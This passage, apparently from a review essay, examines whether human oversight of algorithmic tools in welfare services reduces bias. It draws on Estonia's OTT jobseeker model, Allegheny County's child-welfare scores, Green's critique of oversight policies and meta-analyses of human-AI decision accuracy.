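Critics doubt that officials can reliably explain their decisions or fairly be held responsible for them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining the choice. An official may likewise give a respectable reason for a decision that came from prejudice. The official may also get the blame for a tool's mistake that they had no realistic way of finding.

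A stated reason is useful even when it isn't the true cause of a decision, because the applicant can test it. If an official writes that a woman has €9,000 in savings and she has €900, she can bring a bank statement. A rule-based system can often state its reasons just as precisely, so the main advantage of a person is being able to change the decision when the reason turns out to be false. The Australian official who formally approves care levels lacks this advantage because they have to follow the tool.

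### People are owed consideration as individuals

A predictive model scores someone based on what happened to other people with similar data. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns connects human discretion with individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits. On this view, a jobseeker can reasonably complain about a score even if it is accurate, because nobody considered her own circumstances.

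The best reason for doubt comes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that judgements about individuals also rest on generalisations. An assessor who sees burnt pans and suspects memory loss is relying on what burnt pans usually mean. If he is right, the assessor and the model differ in which generalisations they use and how many, and the assessor's may be worse.

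One reply comes from the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), he accepts that people cannot avoid generalising, but argues that respect requires, among other things, giving reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped their own life through their choices. An official can ask about those choices and follow up an unexpected answer, but one who spends four minutes on a file is unlikely to do so.

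Unlike the other premises, this one is moral, so a study of error rates cannot refute it, though studies can reveal the drawbacks of acting on it. If individual consideration doubles the wait for home care, people who need help washing will go longer without it, and some of them might prefer a quick decision from a formula.

### Four arrangements that share the name

Agencies and suppliers describe quite different arrangements as augmented intelligence, and each would have to do something different to reduce bias.

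**Signing off the tool's result.** The software puts Mrs Walsh on level three, and an official approves it. If officials approve every result, their decisions have exactly the same disparities as the tool's. To reduce those disparities, officials need information beyond the score, time to read it and the power to reject the score. Without these, their approval may do harm by giving Mrs Walsh the impression that somebody has considered her case.

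When officials review only the cases that software or a rule selects, the selection has to include the assessment tool's mistakes. Suppose a tool underestimates the needs of people with dementia, and the agency sends only the most expensive awards for review. Even excellent reviewers will rarely see the people who get too little care. Being selected can also be a burden, for example when a flag delays an advance for someone who cannot pay a bill.

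Officials who treat the tool as one input to their decision are using augmented intelligence as defined here. They have to follow the tool when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong, and do so equally well for every group. The tool's design affects how feasible that is. Pérez-Ortiz compares two programs for examining skin lesions. One only predicts whether a lesion is cancerous. The other also gives probabilities, marks the parts of the image that mattered most, and finds similar cases and relevant research. A doctor using the second program has evidence to check and is less likely to lose the skill of diagnosis, which some doctors worry AI will cause. But a detailed explanation could make a wrong answer more persuasive.

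**Deciding first and then comparing.** The official records a level for Mrs Walsh before seeing the tool's, and reviews the case if the two differ. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question officials are wrong in 20% of cases and the tool in 10%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be wrong in 2% of cases, and they would disagree in 26%. If officials settled every disagreement correctly, the error rate would fall to 2%. It would stay at 20% if they always kept their first answer, and fall to 10% if they always adopted the tool's.

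Having officials decide before they see the tool's assessment catches errors only if the officials and the tool make different mistakes. A tool trained on officials' past decisions may share their prejudices, in which case both will reach the same wrong answer and nobody will review the case. Agencies often buy these tools to save time, and deciding first doesn't save any. It does leave a record of what officials would have decided on their own, which an agency needs to tell whether the tool helps.

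### Estonia's jobseeker tool

Estonia's Unemployment Insurance Fund gives its employment counsellors a predictive model called OTT, from the Estonian for "decision support". Triin Vihalemm and colleagues describe it in a chapter of Ahrweiler's volume. About 70,000 people register as unemployed in Estonia each year. Ordinary employment consultants have 220 to 250 clients and an average of 25 minutes for each. Case managers, who handle harder cases, have 100 to 120 clients and about 45 minutes for each.

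The fund introduced OTT in all its offices in October 2020. According to slides from OECD (2021), it was meant to address the risk that counsellors, while still working out what each person needed, would give too much help to people who would have found a job anyway and notice too late that others were struggling.

#### What it predicts and what counsellors see

OTT estimates the probability that a jobseeker will find work within 180 days and the probability that they will then lose it within the same length of time. It uses 45 indicators, including five years of work history, education, computer skills, past benefits and the number of suitable local vacancies. Since 2022 the model has been a gradient-boosted decision tree, which combines many small decision trees, each built to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The fund retrains it every three months.

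Jobseekers supply some of OTT's data when they register, such as their care duties, language skills and any recent release from prison, according to *Prognoosimudeli OTT kasutamine Eesti Töötukassa töös* (Õiguskantsler, 2025), a letter from Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, who checks that public bodies respect people's rights. OTT does not use data that European law treats as especially sensitive, such as health and ethnicity. But Estonia has a large Russian-speaking minority, so language skills could easily act as a proxy for ethnicity.

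Counsellors see the two probabilities and the ten factors that most affect the person's prospects. They can also rank their clients by risk. They make the final decision about what help to offer, and can take account of information from the client that OTT does not have.

Accounts differ on when counsellors get the estimate. The Õiguskantsler puts it at the 35th day after registration, whereas OECD's *OTT2* (2026), which describes the tool's successor, puts it at registration. The timing matters for bias because an estimate given on the first day could shape the counsellor's view of the client. By the 35th day, the counsellor has probably met the client and formed a view, which is close to making a judgement first and then comparing it with the estimate.

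#### How counsellors used it

Vihalemm and colleagues interviewed nine of the fund's specialists in the tool's early days, along with managers and developers. The specialists said the tool's predictions were mostly accurate, but they seldom used them with clients. The fund required them to rate each prediction as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic, and one described OTT as basically "a duty to give feedback".

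They had several reasons. They could not add what they knew about a client's motivation or health, so the prediction ignored the facts they considered most important. Some did not understand how the tool worked, even with a 22-page manual, and their training had come long before they needed it. The tool also did not reduce the paperwork that took time away from counselling. In Engelbart's terms, the fund had supplied the tool but not yet the methods and training. The OECD reports that newer staff were later more likely to use the tool than experienced ones. The fund involved counsellors from the start in designing the tool's successor.

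Office managers found OTT more useful because they could see which clients were likely to need the most help and share them out more evenly among staff. So OTT most clearly influenced who counselled a jobseeker and for how long, and individual counsellors could not easily correct that effect.

#### What the research can establish

The interviews are good evidence that staff who are free to depart from a tool can largely ignore it. They cannot show how often this happened across some 350 specialists, because the sample was small and the researchers did not watch anyone at work. The interviewers were also from the University of Tartu, which had helped develop OTT. The researchers did not examine whether the service became better or fairer.

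In staff feedback, 93% of counsellors judged the scores accurate, but they gave these ratings after seeing the score, and some resented having to give them at all. The OECD reports that the original tool had over 95% prediction accuracy, but does not say how the fund measured it or how it varied between groups. A single overall figure cannot show whether a tool is biased. In an extreme case, a tool could be right for 95% of jobseekers and wrong for every member of a minority that made up the other 5%.

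In 2024 Estonia's Chancellor of Justice (Õiguskantsler) and her advisers watched ten employees counsel 18 people. She concluded that using OTT did not violate clients' fundamental rights, and her advisers found no sign of discrimination, though she asked the fund to explain the tool more clearly to jobseekers. A sample of 18 people is too small to detect a moderate difference in error rates, though it could reveal an openly unfair counsellor. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) found that most of the roughly 30 AI tools in its survey, which included OTT, were still in testing and had not brought significant gains.

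The fund could learn much more by withholding the scores from a random group of counsellors. It could then compare how soon the two groups' clients found work, how much help they got, and whether the differences between Estonian and Russian speakers grew or shrank.

#### From advising counsellors to replacing some meetings

The successor, OTT2, updates its predictions when something changes, such as a jobseeker finishing a course. In April 2026 the fund planned to begin a pilot in which counselling would no longer be mandatory for the roughly 20% of new jobseekers with the lowest risk. As of July, the OECD had reported no results.

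For these jobseekers, the score can also affect whether they meet a counsellor at all. If OTT2 wrongly rates someone as low-risk, perhaps because it has no data on their depression, they may never have the meeting in which a counsellor would have found out. Vihalemm and colleagues had proposed automating simple cases, keeping people in charge of complex ones, and giving extra human help to clients with poor digital skills. This is slightly different from sorting people by risk, because someone with good job prospects can still have a complex case.

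A bill in the Estonian parliament would go further by ending the monthly counselling requirement for many jobseekers from January 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *Unemployed people may no longer need monthly counselling* (2026). Young people at high risk of unemployment would get four sessions a month. It is unclear whether OTT2 would help decide who gets more or less counselling. The case for redirecting the time is reasonable because many people find work without help, but the fund would need to check a random sample of those it left alone.

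### The claims that evidence can test

Someone who believes that people are owed individual consideration may want a human decision even if it is slightly less accurate. The argument that augmented intelligence reduces bias is separate and depends on two testable claims.

One argument for augmented intelligence is that officials and the tool together make fewer errors than either would alone. To test this, researchers have to compare the combination with officials working alone and with the tool working alone. If officials do better with the tool than without it, but worse than the tool by itself, their overrides add more errors than they correct.

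The other claim is that people and AI together produce smaller unjustified disparities, which can be false even when the number of errors falls. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups qualify for home care, and the tool alone would wrongly refuse 100 in Group A and 120 in Group B. Officials correct 60 of the refusals in Group A but only 20 in Group B, perhaps because they find the explanations of people like themselves easier to believe. Wrong refusals fall from 220 to 140, and both groups are better off. But the gap between them grows from 2 percentage points to 6, which an agency would miss if it counted only total errors.

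## The case against relying on human oversight

Governments often let an agency use an assessment tool on condition that a person oversees it, but they rarely ask for evidence that people can do this well. Green (2022) makes this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 policy documents from around the world. He argues that people mostly cannot oversee tools in the way these policies expect, and that the requirement does harm by making faulty tools look safe and leaving frontline staff to take the blame for them. His criticism concerns people who judge a tool's individual results, not analysts who monitor error rates across a whole system.

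### What the policies expect of people

Twenty of the documents, of which the GDPR is the best known, restrict decisions that software makes entirely on its own. Twelve of these laws and bills also let people ask for a human review afterwards. Green points out that an agency can avoid the restriction by having an employee sign each result. In many of the most serious decisions, a person already has the final say, so the restriction doesn't apply. A later review helps only those who know they can ask for one and are able to wait for it.

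Another 14 documents emphasise that officials must have discretion to depart from the tool's advice. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, uses a predictive model to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county told critics that supervisors have "full discretion" over these decisions. Green argues that discretion helps only if officials disagree with the tool in the right cases, and he cites research in which people rejected good advice and followed bad advice. In several parts of the United States, judges often detained defendants whom a risk tool had recommended for release.

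The remaining seven documents require oversight to be "meaningful". None of them defines the word, but Green finds three conditions in them: officials must be able to reject the result, understand how the tool works, and weigh all the other relevant information. He doubts that meeting these conditions would help much. Officials can often already reject results. Explanations sometimes make people trust a wrong result more, and training reduces but does not eliminate the tendency to defer to software.

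Another objection is that an agency usually adopts a tool because it expects the tool to predict better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to catch the tool's mistakes. If they have only the information the tool had, this may be harder than making the prediction themselves. The objection is weaker when an official has information the tool lacks, as with the burnt pans in Mrs Walsh's kitchen.

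Green's survey shows what governments and suppliers promise, not how agencies work. Only 23 of the 41 documents are laws or bills. Ten of the 14 documents that emphasise discretion concern American risk tools for courts and child welfare, and these ten include suppliers' manuals and court judgments. Much of his evidence about human failings comes from experiments, courts and police forces. He also cites a study of the Allegheny model in which staff overrode many of the model's errors. His evidence gives stronger support to the claim that governments have not shown that oversight works than to the claim that people cannot provide it.

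### How oversight protects a bad tool

Green's second argument is that a promise of oversight can end a debate about whether an agency should use a tool at all. His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial model that estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court was worried about errors and bias in the model, but it allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have given the same one without the score.

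Green sees a contradiction here. If the scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them; if they do, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply. This oversimplifies slightly, because a judge could give a score some weight alongside other evidence, as with an employer's reference, and it might matter in one case but not in another. Green's better point is that people find it hard to limit a score's influence in this way and often do not notice that it has affected them.

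He argues similarly that if officials often have to override a tool, the agency should improve it or stop using it, and that if the tool leaves out something essential, the agency should add it. This advice is sensible for a known fault, such as a bad label. But no designer can list every fact that might matter in a care assessment, so this standard would rule out almost any tool for such work, including one that helped staff more often than it misled them.

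Oversight also changes who gets the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

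According to Green, Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker model as objective and precise, but when critics raised its limitations, it described the model as only a "second opinion" for advisers to review. The Austrian court that approved the model in 2025 also relied on the advisers' power to override it. But having that power does not mean advisers would have used it to correct the model.

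### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green proposes "institutional oversight," in which an agency has to justify a tool before using it in important decisions. He does not conclude that software should decide alone or that governments should reject all algorithms.

The agency would first have to explain in writing why the tool is appropriate. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the tool was, including, in Green's view, facial recognition by police. For other uses, whether a tool is appropriate would depend on how much the decision needs individual judgement and how far tests show that the tool is reliable, fair and open to inspection.

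| | Little need for discretion | Much need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | People decide; the tool helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide without the tool |
| **More trustworthy tool** | The tool decides most or all cases | People decide; the tool helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

An energy discount for everyone on a certain benefit would belong in the bottom left of this grid. Home care needs much more discretion, so even a well-tested tool could only advise, and only if the advice improved decisions.

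If people will work with the tool, the agency would also have to test how they use it. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap experiments on members of the public to find problems and try out remedies. Researchers would then repeat the most promising versions with the officials who would do the job. The agency could adopt the tool only if these tests suggested that it improved decisions and that staff could perform the oversight expected of them. After that, the agency would have to keep monitoring overrides, including for racial disparities, because the way people use a tool can change.

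The agency would then publish its case, and could not use the tool until the public or an elected body had approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar rule for surveillance technology. City departments must report on what they want to use, and the city council decides after a public meeting.

This procedure would have exposed some known problems earlier. Australia published information about its aged care funding algorithm eleven months after the results became binding, whereas Green would have required publication and approval first. But officials may check the tool more carefully in an experiment than they would at work, because they may have more time than usual and know that researchers are watching. Public approval is also a weak protection for unpopular groups, since a council could approve a fraud model because its voters want more checks on immigrants.

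### "Human in the loop"

Suppliers and governments often describe a system as having a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that this phrase reassures people without telling them what the human does. They compare using it this way to greenwashing, in which a company makes a product sound better for the environment than it is.

The phrase "human in the loop" makes sense for a remotely controlled machine. Its sensors send information to an operator, the operator sends back an instruction, and the sensors show what happened. Wilson and colleagues point out that decision systems lack this feedback. In a benefits office, for instance, information arrives from many places and the decision goes out in a letter. An official who approves a wrong refusal may never find out that it was wrong, and so cannot learn from it.

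Using the phrase loosely can bring a legal advantage, because involving a person can take a system outside some of the GDPR's rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires effective human oversight, but Wilson and colleagues say the legal meaning of that requirement is not yet clear.

*Humanwashing* accepts that people and machines can work well together. It recommends asking what effect the person has on decisions, and what evidence there is for that effect. Britain's check on benefit advances does fairly well on the first question, since staff approve many of the requests that the model flags. However, the paper is an argument about the language used to describe human oversight, and does not measure how often that language misleads anyone.

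Wilson and colleagues also note that people rarely use "in the loop" to describe the person whose case is being decided. Ji (2026) develops this point further in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. Researchers who study oversight usually ask whether a judge or caseworker still exercises good judgement when using AI, but Ji thinks it matters more whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision.

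The usual ways of helping people challenge a decision are limited. Some researchers have developed methods that tell people what would have to change for them to get a different result. For example, an unemployed woman might learn that another year in work would raise her score. But Ji objects that this help usually comes after someone else has set the goal. The woman can try to improve her score, but she has no say in whether the employment service should allocate training by people's chances of finding work, or whether care duties should count against women but not men.

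Ji mainly discusses how AI affects major choices about a person's life, and does not test a remedy for welfare decisions. Still, the argument shows a gap in most oversight policies. An attentive official may protect an applicant from a mistake under the existing rules, but usually has no authority to change those rules, and the applicant has even less influence over them.

### The case for refusing some predictions

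Some critics conclude that agencies should not use certain tools, even with human oversight. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about systems that make decisions about people by using machine learning to predict something about their future. It considers such systems illegitimate unless the developer can justify them.

To show why, they invent a state called West Dakota, which abolishes its minimum driving age. Teenagers must instead pass a driving test and get a low enough score from a model that predicts accidents. Neighbourhood and wealth are strong predictors, so poor and minority teenagers are refused more often. Some families move house to get a better score. The model is also less accurate than expected, partly because the designers had too few accidents to learn from and used speeding violations instead. Teenagers who fail can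 appeal, but nobody has explained the decision well enough for them to do so effectively.

Wang and colleagues think most other uses of such predictions are just as bad, and that people accept them only because they are familiar. But the comparison depends on what the model replaces. A minimum age and a driving test are simple rules that treat everyone alike, whereas the alternative in a welfare office may be a caseworker's unexplained judgement.

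The paper identifies seven flaws and argues that better engineering cannot easily fix them. They include badly chosen labels, and training data that differ from the cases the model is used on. Two others are especially relevant to social assessment.

A good prediction may not show what to do. Austria's jobseeker model, for example, forecast who would find work, not who would benefit from training. Supporters of predictive models, including Jon Kleinberg, have compared some policy decisions to taking an umbrella, where you only need to know whether it will rain because the umbrella does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues found no real application like this among those they analysed.

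Fair appeals are also expensive. An agency may buy a model to save staff time, but it then needs staff to explain the results, hear challenges and correct the data. This work may use up much of the saving, but without it people have no realistic way to correct a mistake.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of this kind of system, and examined eight in detail. These included the Allegheny model and the American health model that predicted costs instead of illness. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight. But they chose those systems because the consequences were serious, so the results do not show how common the flaws are elsewhere.

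The argument also covers fewer welfare tools than its title might suggest. It applies to the Austrian and Estonian jobseeker models, which predict future employment, but not to Robodebt or Australia's aged care tool, which follow rules. Britain's advances model is a doubtful case because it estimates whether a request is fraudulent now. The authors also say their criticism applies less when a person uses the score as one of several factors, which is how augmented intelligence is meant to work.

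In the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues argue that these systems "fail on [their] own terms", rather than calling them presumptively illegitimate. All four authors later wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) with a much larger group. It treats a predictive tool as a policy that researchers should evaluate in the setting where an agency uses it. A tool could pass such an evaluation. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) similarly proposes questions an agency should answer before building a tool, including whether its planned prediction target is suitable.

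### Ranking people when resources are scarce

Even accurate predictions can produce large disparities if an agency uses them to rank people for scarce help. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows this mathematically for strict ranking, in which everyone in the top category gets help before anyone in the next.

Suppose 1,000 people need housing, half from Group A and half from Group B. The top category contains 150 people from Group A and 50 from Group B, and everyone else is in the lower category. Within each category, everyone has the same chance.

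| Homes available | Group A housed | Group B housed | Gap | Group A's chance compared with Group B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 65% | 55% | 10 points | 1.2 times |
| 100 | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 3 times |

The gap in percentage points is the same in both rows, so an agency that measured only that gap would see no change. But when there are fewer homes, someone from Group A is three times as likely to get one, instead of only slightly more likely. Because no official has discriminated and the ranking has no errors, a person who checked every case would find nothing to correct.

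Moon and Guha compare strict ranking with a weighted system, which gives each category a fixed share of the places. They used data on people in Toronto's homeless shelters in October 2024 and assumed there was housing for 5% of them. When families came strictly before single adults, refugee claimants had a 5.5% chance of getting housing and other people had a 4.4% chance, a relative difference of 26%. Reserving 70% of the places for families and 30% for single adults reduced the difference to 13%.

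Weighting can harm the people in greatest need. In the invented example, if the agency reserved half of the 100 homes for each category, Group A's advantage would fall from 3 times to about 1.5 times. But people in the top category would have a 25% chance of a home instead of 50%. If that category really contains the people in greatest need, fewer of them would be housed.

Moon and Guha do not want to abolish ranking. They recognise that a lottery or a simple queue may be unacceptable when some people need help much more urgently than others. Their result also applies to rankings that officials make on paper, so it is not an argument against software in particular. It shows that some disparities come from setting priorities during a shortage, and that neither a better model nor a more careful caseworker can remove them.

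### Letting affected people shape the criteria

If oversight comes too late to change the rules, the people affected by those rules could help write them. The AI FORA project tried to develop a way to do this. It studied social assessment in Germany, Spain, Estonia, Ukraine, the United States, Nigeria, Iran, India and China, and ended in December 2024 after three and a half years, according to Mainz University's *How could artificial intelligence be used globally to increase fairness*. The researchers found that ideas of fairness differed between and within countries, and concluded that no single assessment system would suit them all.

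The project's second volume, *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services* (Ahrweiler and Gilbert, 2026), sets out the method. Researchers first map the rules officials now use to make decisions, then build a simulation in which invented applicants and officials follow them. They turn the simulation into a game for social workers, policymakers, charities and others, who play it, argue about the results and propose better rules. The researchers then put the new rules into the simulation to look for unintended effects, and try them on an artificial population that resembles the real one.

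Finally, they train a prototype tool on decisions made under the new rules, which participants review. The tool avoids copying prejudice from officials' past decisions, but it could still copy prejudice from the participants. Because participants vote on changes to the rules, a majority could also overlook what a small group needs. To include people who might not speak freely in front of officials, the project held "Safe Spaces" for vulnerable groups at Benedictine monasteries.

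Albert Sabater and colleagues describe the fullest trial in Ahrweiler and Gilbert's volume. It took place in Catalonia, where social workers use a form called the Self-Sufficiency Matrix to rate people in 13 areas of life. For the trial's game, the researchers reduced the form to six areas, including income, housing and health, and asked social workers to share a limited budget among applicants with complex needs.

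The players often reached different decisions about identical applicants, even though they used the same form. They realised that the form left out criteria they used routinely in their work. They agreed that agencies should develop a shared way of interpreting it, with training based on example cases. An agency would benefit from knowing this before automating anything, and could not have learned it from the form alone.

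The results of the simulation are less informative. In Sabater and colleagues' example, 8 of the 12 applicants shown got worse under the original rules, while all 12 improved under the revised ones. But the applicants started with different scores in the two runs, and the simulation automatically improves the score of anyone who receives support. The comparison therefore cannot show that the revised rules would help real people. It also provides no evidence about bias, because it does not compare groups.

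Sabater and colleagues worked mostly with social workers and officials, so applicants had less influence on this part of the project than its aims might suggest. Martha Bicket, who reviews three of the case studies in the same volume, reports that only Spain completed every step. In Estonia, university students played the game because the researchers had limited access to people in the employment service. In Germany, the researchers built a simulation of the asylum process but did not use it for a game.

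The volume's policy proposals mostly concern what should happen once a tool is in use. Workshops in Spain led to calls for continuous audits, more openness and a permanent role for participants in oversight. Sabater and colleagues also want governments to employ more people who can explain AI research to policymakers, and political constraints to researchers. In another chapter, Erik Johnston and Reeham Mohammed propose that institutions monitor bias together, because a bias in one agency's system can affect the next.

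### How defenders reply

Defenders of augmented intelligence point out that removing a tool returns the decision to unaided staff, as happened in Amsterdam, and that those staff may be inconsistent or prejudiced. Green's proposal is open to this objection because it keeps human decisions as the default until an agency shows that the tool helps, even though the existing arrangement never had to pass such a test. Testing both would be fairer, particularly where officials' decisions already differ widely between groups.

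Critics can answer that an agency has a third option, a simple formula that staff can work out by hand. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that such formulas are about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks. A claimant could check one much more easily, though it could still repeat old disadvantages.

Defenders also say that poor oversight is a reason to improve it rather than abandon it. Green accepts that some improvement is likely. He suggests asking officials for a preliminary decision before they see the tool's result. He also suggests studying whether it helps to require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. He says it is an open question how much such changes can improve oversight. Better oversight would address his complaint that staff miss errors, but it would not settle whether a county should score families for risk at all.

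Nobody in AI FORA has yet shown that participation reduces disparities in real decisions. An agency could test this by applying its existing rules and the participants' rules to the same past applications, and having independent assessors judge each person's needs without knowing either result. It could then compare how often each set of rules gave too little help to people in different groups. If the gaps between groups stayed the same, participants might still reasonably prefer their own rules because they had a say in them, but the agency could not claim to have reduced bias.

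## Whether staff correct the tool's mistakes

Even if the criteria were rewritten with the people they affect, a tool would still get some cases wrong. An official would have to notice those cases and leave the correct results alone.

### When overrides help

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone qualifies for a grant, and is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. Staff who override the tool reduce the number of errors only if most of their overrides are correct, which is hard when the tool is usually right.

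| Right results that staff override | Wrong results that staff override | Errors created | Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 10% | 30% | 80 | 60 | 78% |
| 5% | 50% | 40 | 100 | 86% |

In the second row, officials are three times as likely to override a wrong result as a right one. That sounds like decent judgement, yet they leave applicants slightly worse off than the tool alone would have. With four right results for every wrong one, officials have to override wrong results more than four times as often as right ones before they do any good. For a tool with accuracy a, overrides help only if:

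Share of wrong results overridden / share of right results overridden > a / (1 − a)

For overrides to improve accuracy, staff must be more than 1.5 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one if the tool is right 60% of the time, and more than 19 times as likely if it is right 95% of the time. So if an agency improves its tool but staff get no better at spotting mistakes, overrides that used to improve accuracy can start to reduce it. The task is even harder with eight funding levels instead of two answers, because an official may rightly reject level three and then choose the wrong replacement.

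The findings above compare staff using the tool with the tool alone. Staff using the tool can also be compared with staff working without it. If the tool alone is right 80% of the time, staff alone 65%, and staff using the tool 78%, then staff do slightly worse than the tool but much better than they would without it. People who say that human oversight "works" or "fails" often have only one of these comparisons in mind.

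### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County accidentally showed its hotline staff wrong scores, which no agency could ethically do on purpose to study how staff respond. Its tool, introduced in August 2016, scores each report of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chances that a child will be removed from home or become the subject of another report. If the estimate for removal is high enough, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the hotline worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some facts about families, so staff saw scores that were too low or too high.

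De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score each family should have had. This let them separate cases with the same displayed score into those where the score was correct and those where it was wrong. If staff had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated both groups equally often.

Staff often investigated cases that the tool had scored too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

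Staff were less good at discounting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Some investigations of the mistakenly labelled cases may have been justified for other reasons, such as what the caller had said.

Some evidence also suggests that staff were right to investigate the families whose scores were too low. A social worker who visits a family decides separately whether to offer it services. In the 11 to 15 band, social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

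Staff did pay attention to the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases that should have had the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. They could work around the fault without knowing about it, because they heard the call and could look up the correct facts in the county's records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, which may not be true of their successors.

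This is the best evidence that staff can correct a tool in real social assessment, but it covers only mistakes caused by wrong input data. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed score with the score the same model produced from the correct data. If the model overestimated the risk in some families, the recalculated score would too, and the comparison would not reveal it. The Allegheny staff had other information to check the score against, much like a benefits official who sees an income of zero on the screen and a payslip in the file. The Dutch officials who received a high score with no reason attached had much less.

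### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

Experiments, unlike Allegheny's records, make it possible to compare people alone, software alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 such experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, giving 370 comparisons. It puts results from different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation.

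People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output.

Combining people with AI beat either alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Both patterns appeared in one experiment in the collection, which used the same design for two tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

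This is awkward for an agency that bought its tool to outperform its staff. However, "the better of the two" is a demanding standard, because the researchers could see afterwards which had performed better. An agency that has never measured the performance of its tool or its staff cannot simply choose the better one.

Results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text, they appeared to do better (g = 0.19), but with only 34 comparisons that gain could be chance. Deciding eligibility is a decision task, while drafting a case note is a creation task. The possible gain in creation tasks is only limited reassurance about AI-written notes, because a well-written note can still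 leave out a diagnosis.

It was unclear for a while whether the loss would persist as AI changed. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The newest figures suggest that the loss has persisted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI and found 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

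Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new analysis tested the AI by itself, so the comparison with AI alone rests on much less evidence than the comparison with people alone. AI agents also searched for and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. Experiments that included explanations of the AI's output showed larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found that explanations had no significant effect.

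Results varied very widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average can be used to predict what would happen in a benefits office. The newer analysis also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based systems, which make up most of the tools agencies now use to score people, so it is more relevant to staff who ask a chatbot about the rules.

### Benefits caseworkers with a fallible chatbot

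*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation directly in an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the American food assistance programme. The questions came from common errors in real cases and were deliberately hard. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up.

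The researchers randomly chose 31 caseworkers to answer the questions without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be correct, so they could vary the chatbot's accuracy between caseworkers.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
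| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average. But raising its accuracy above about 80% added little, and caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot still got about a quarter of the questions wrong because they rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, though copying its answers would have given them 100%.

Caseworkers also accepted bad advice. Without the chatbot, they answered 75% of easy questions correctly, but when it gave a wrong suggestion, they answered only about 30% correctly. Many evidently gave up a correct answer they would have reached on their own.

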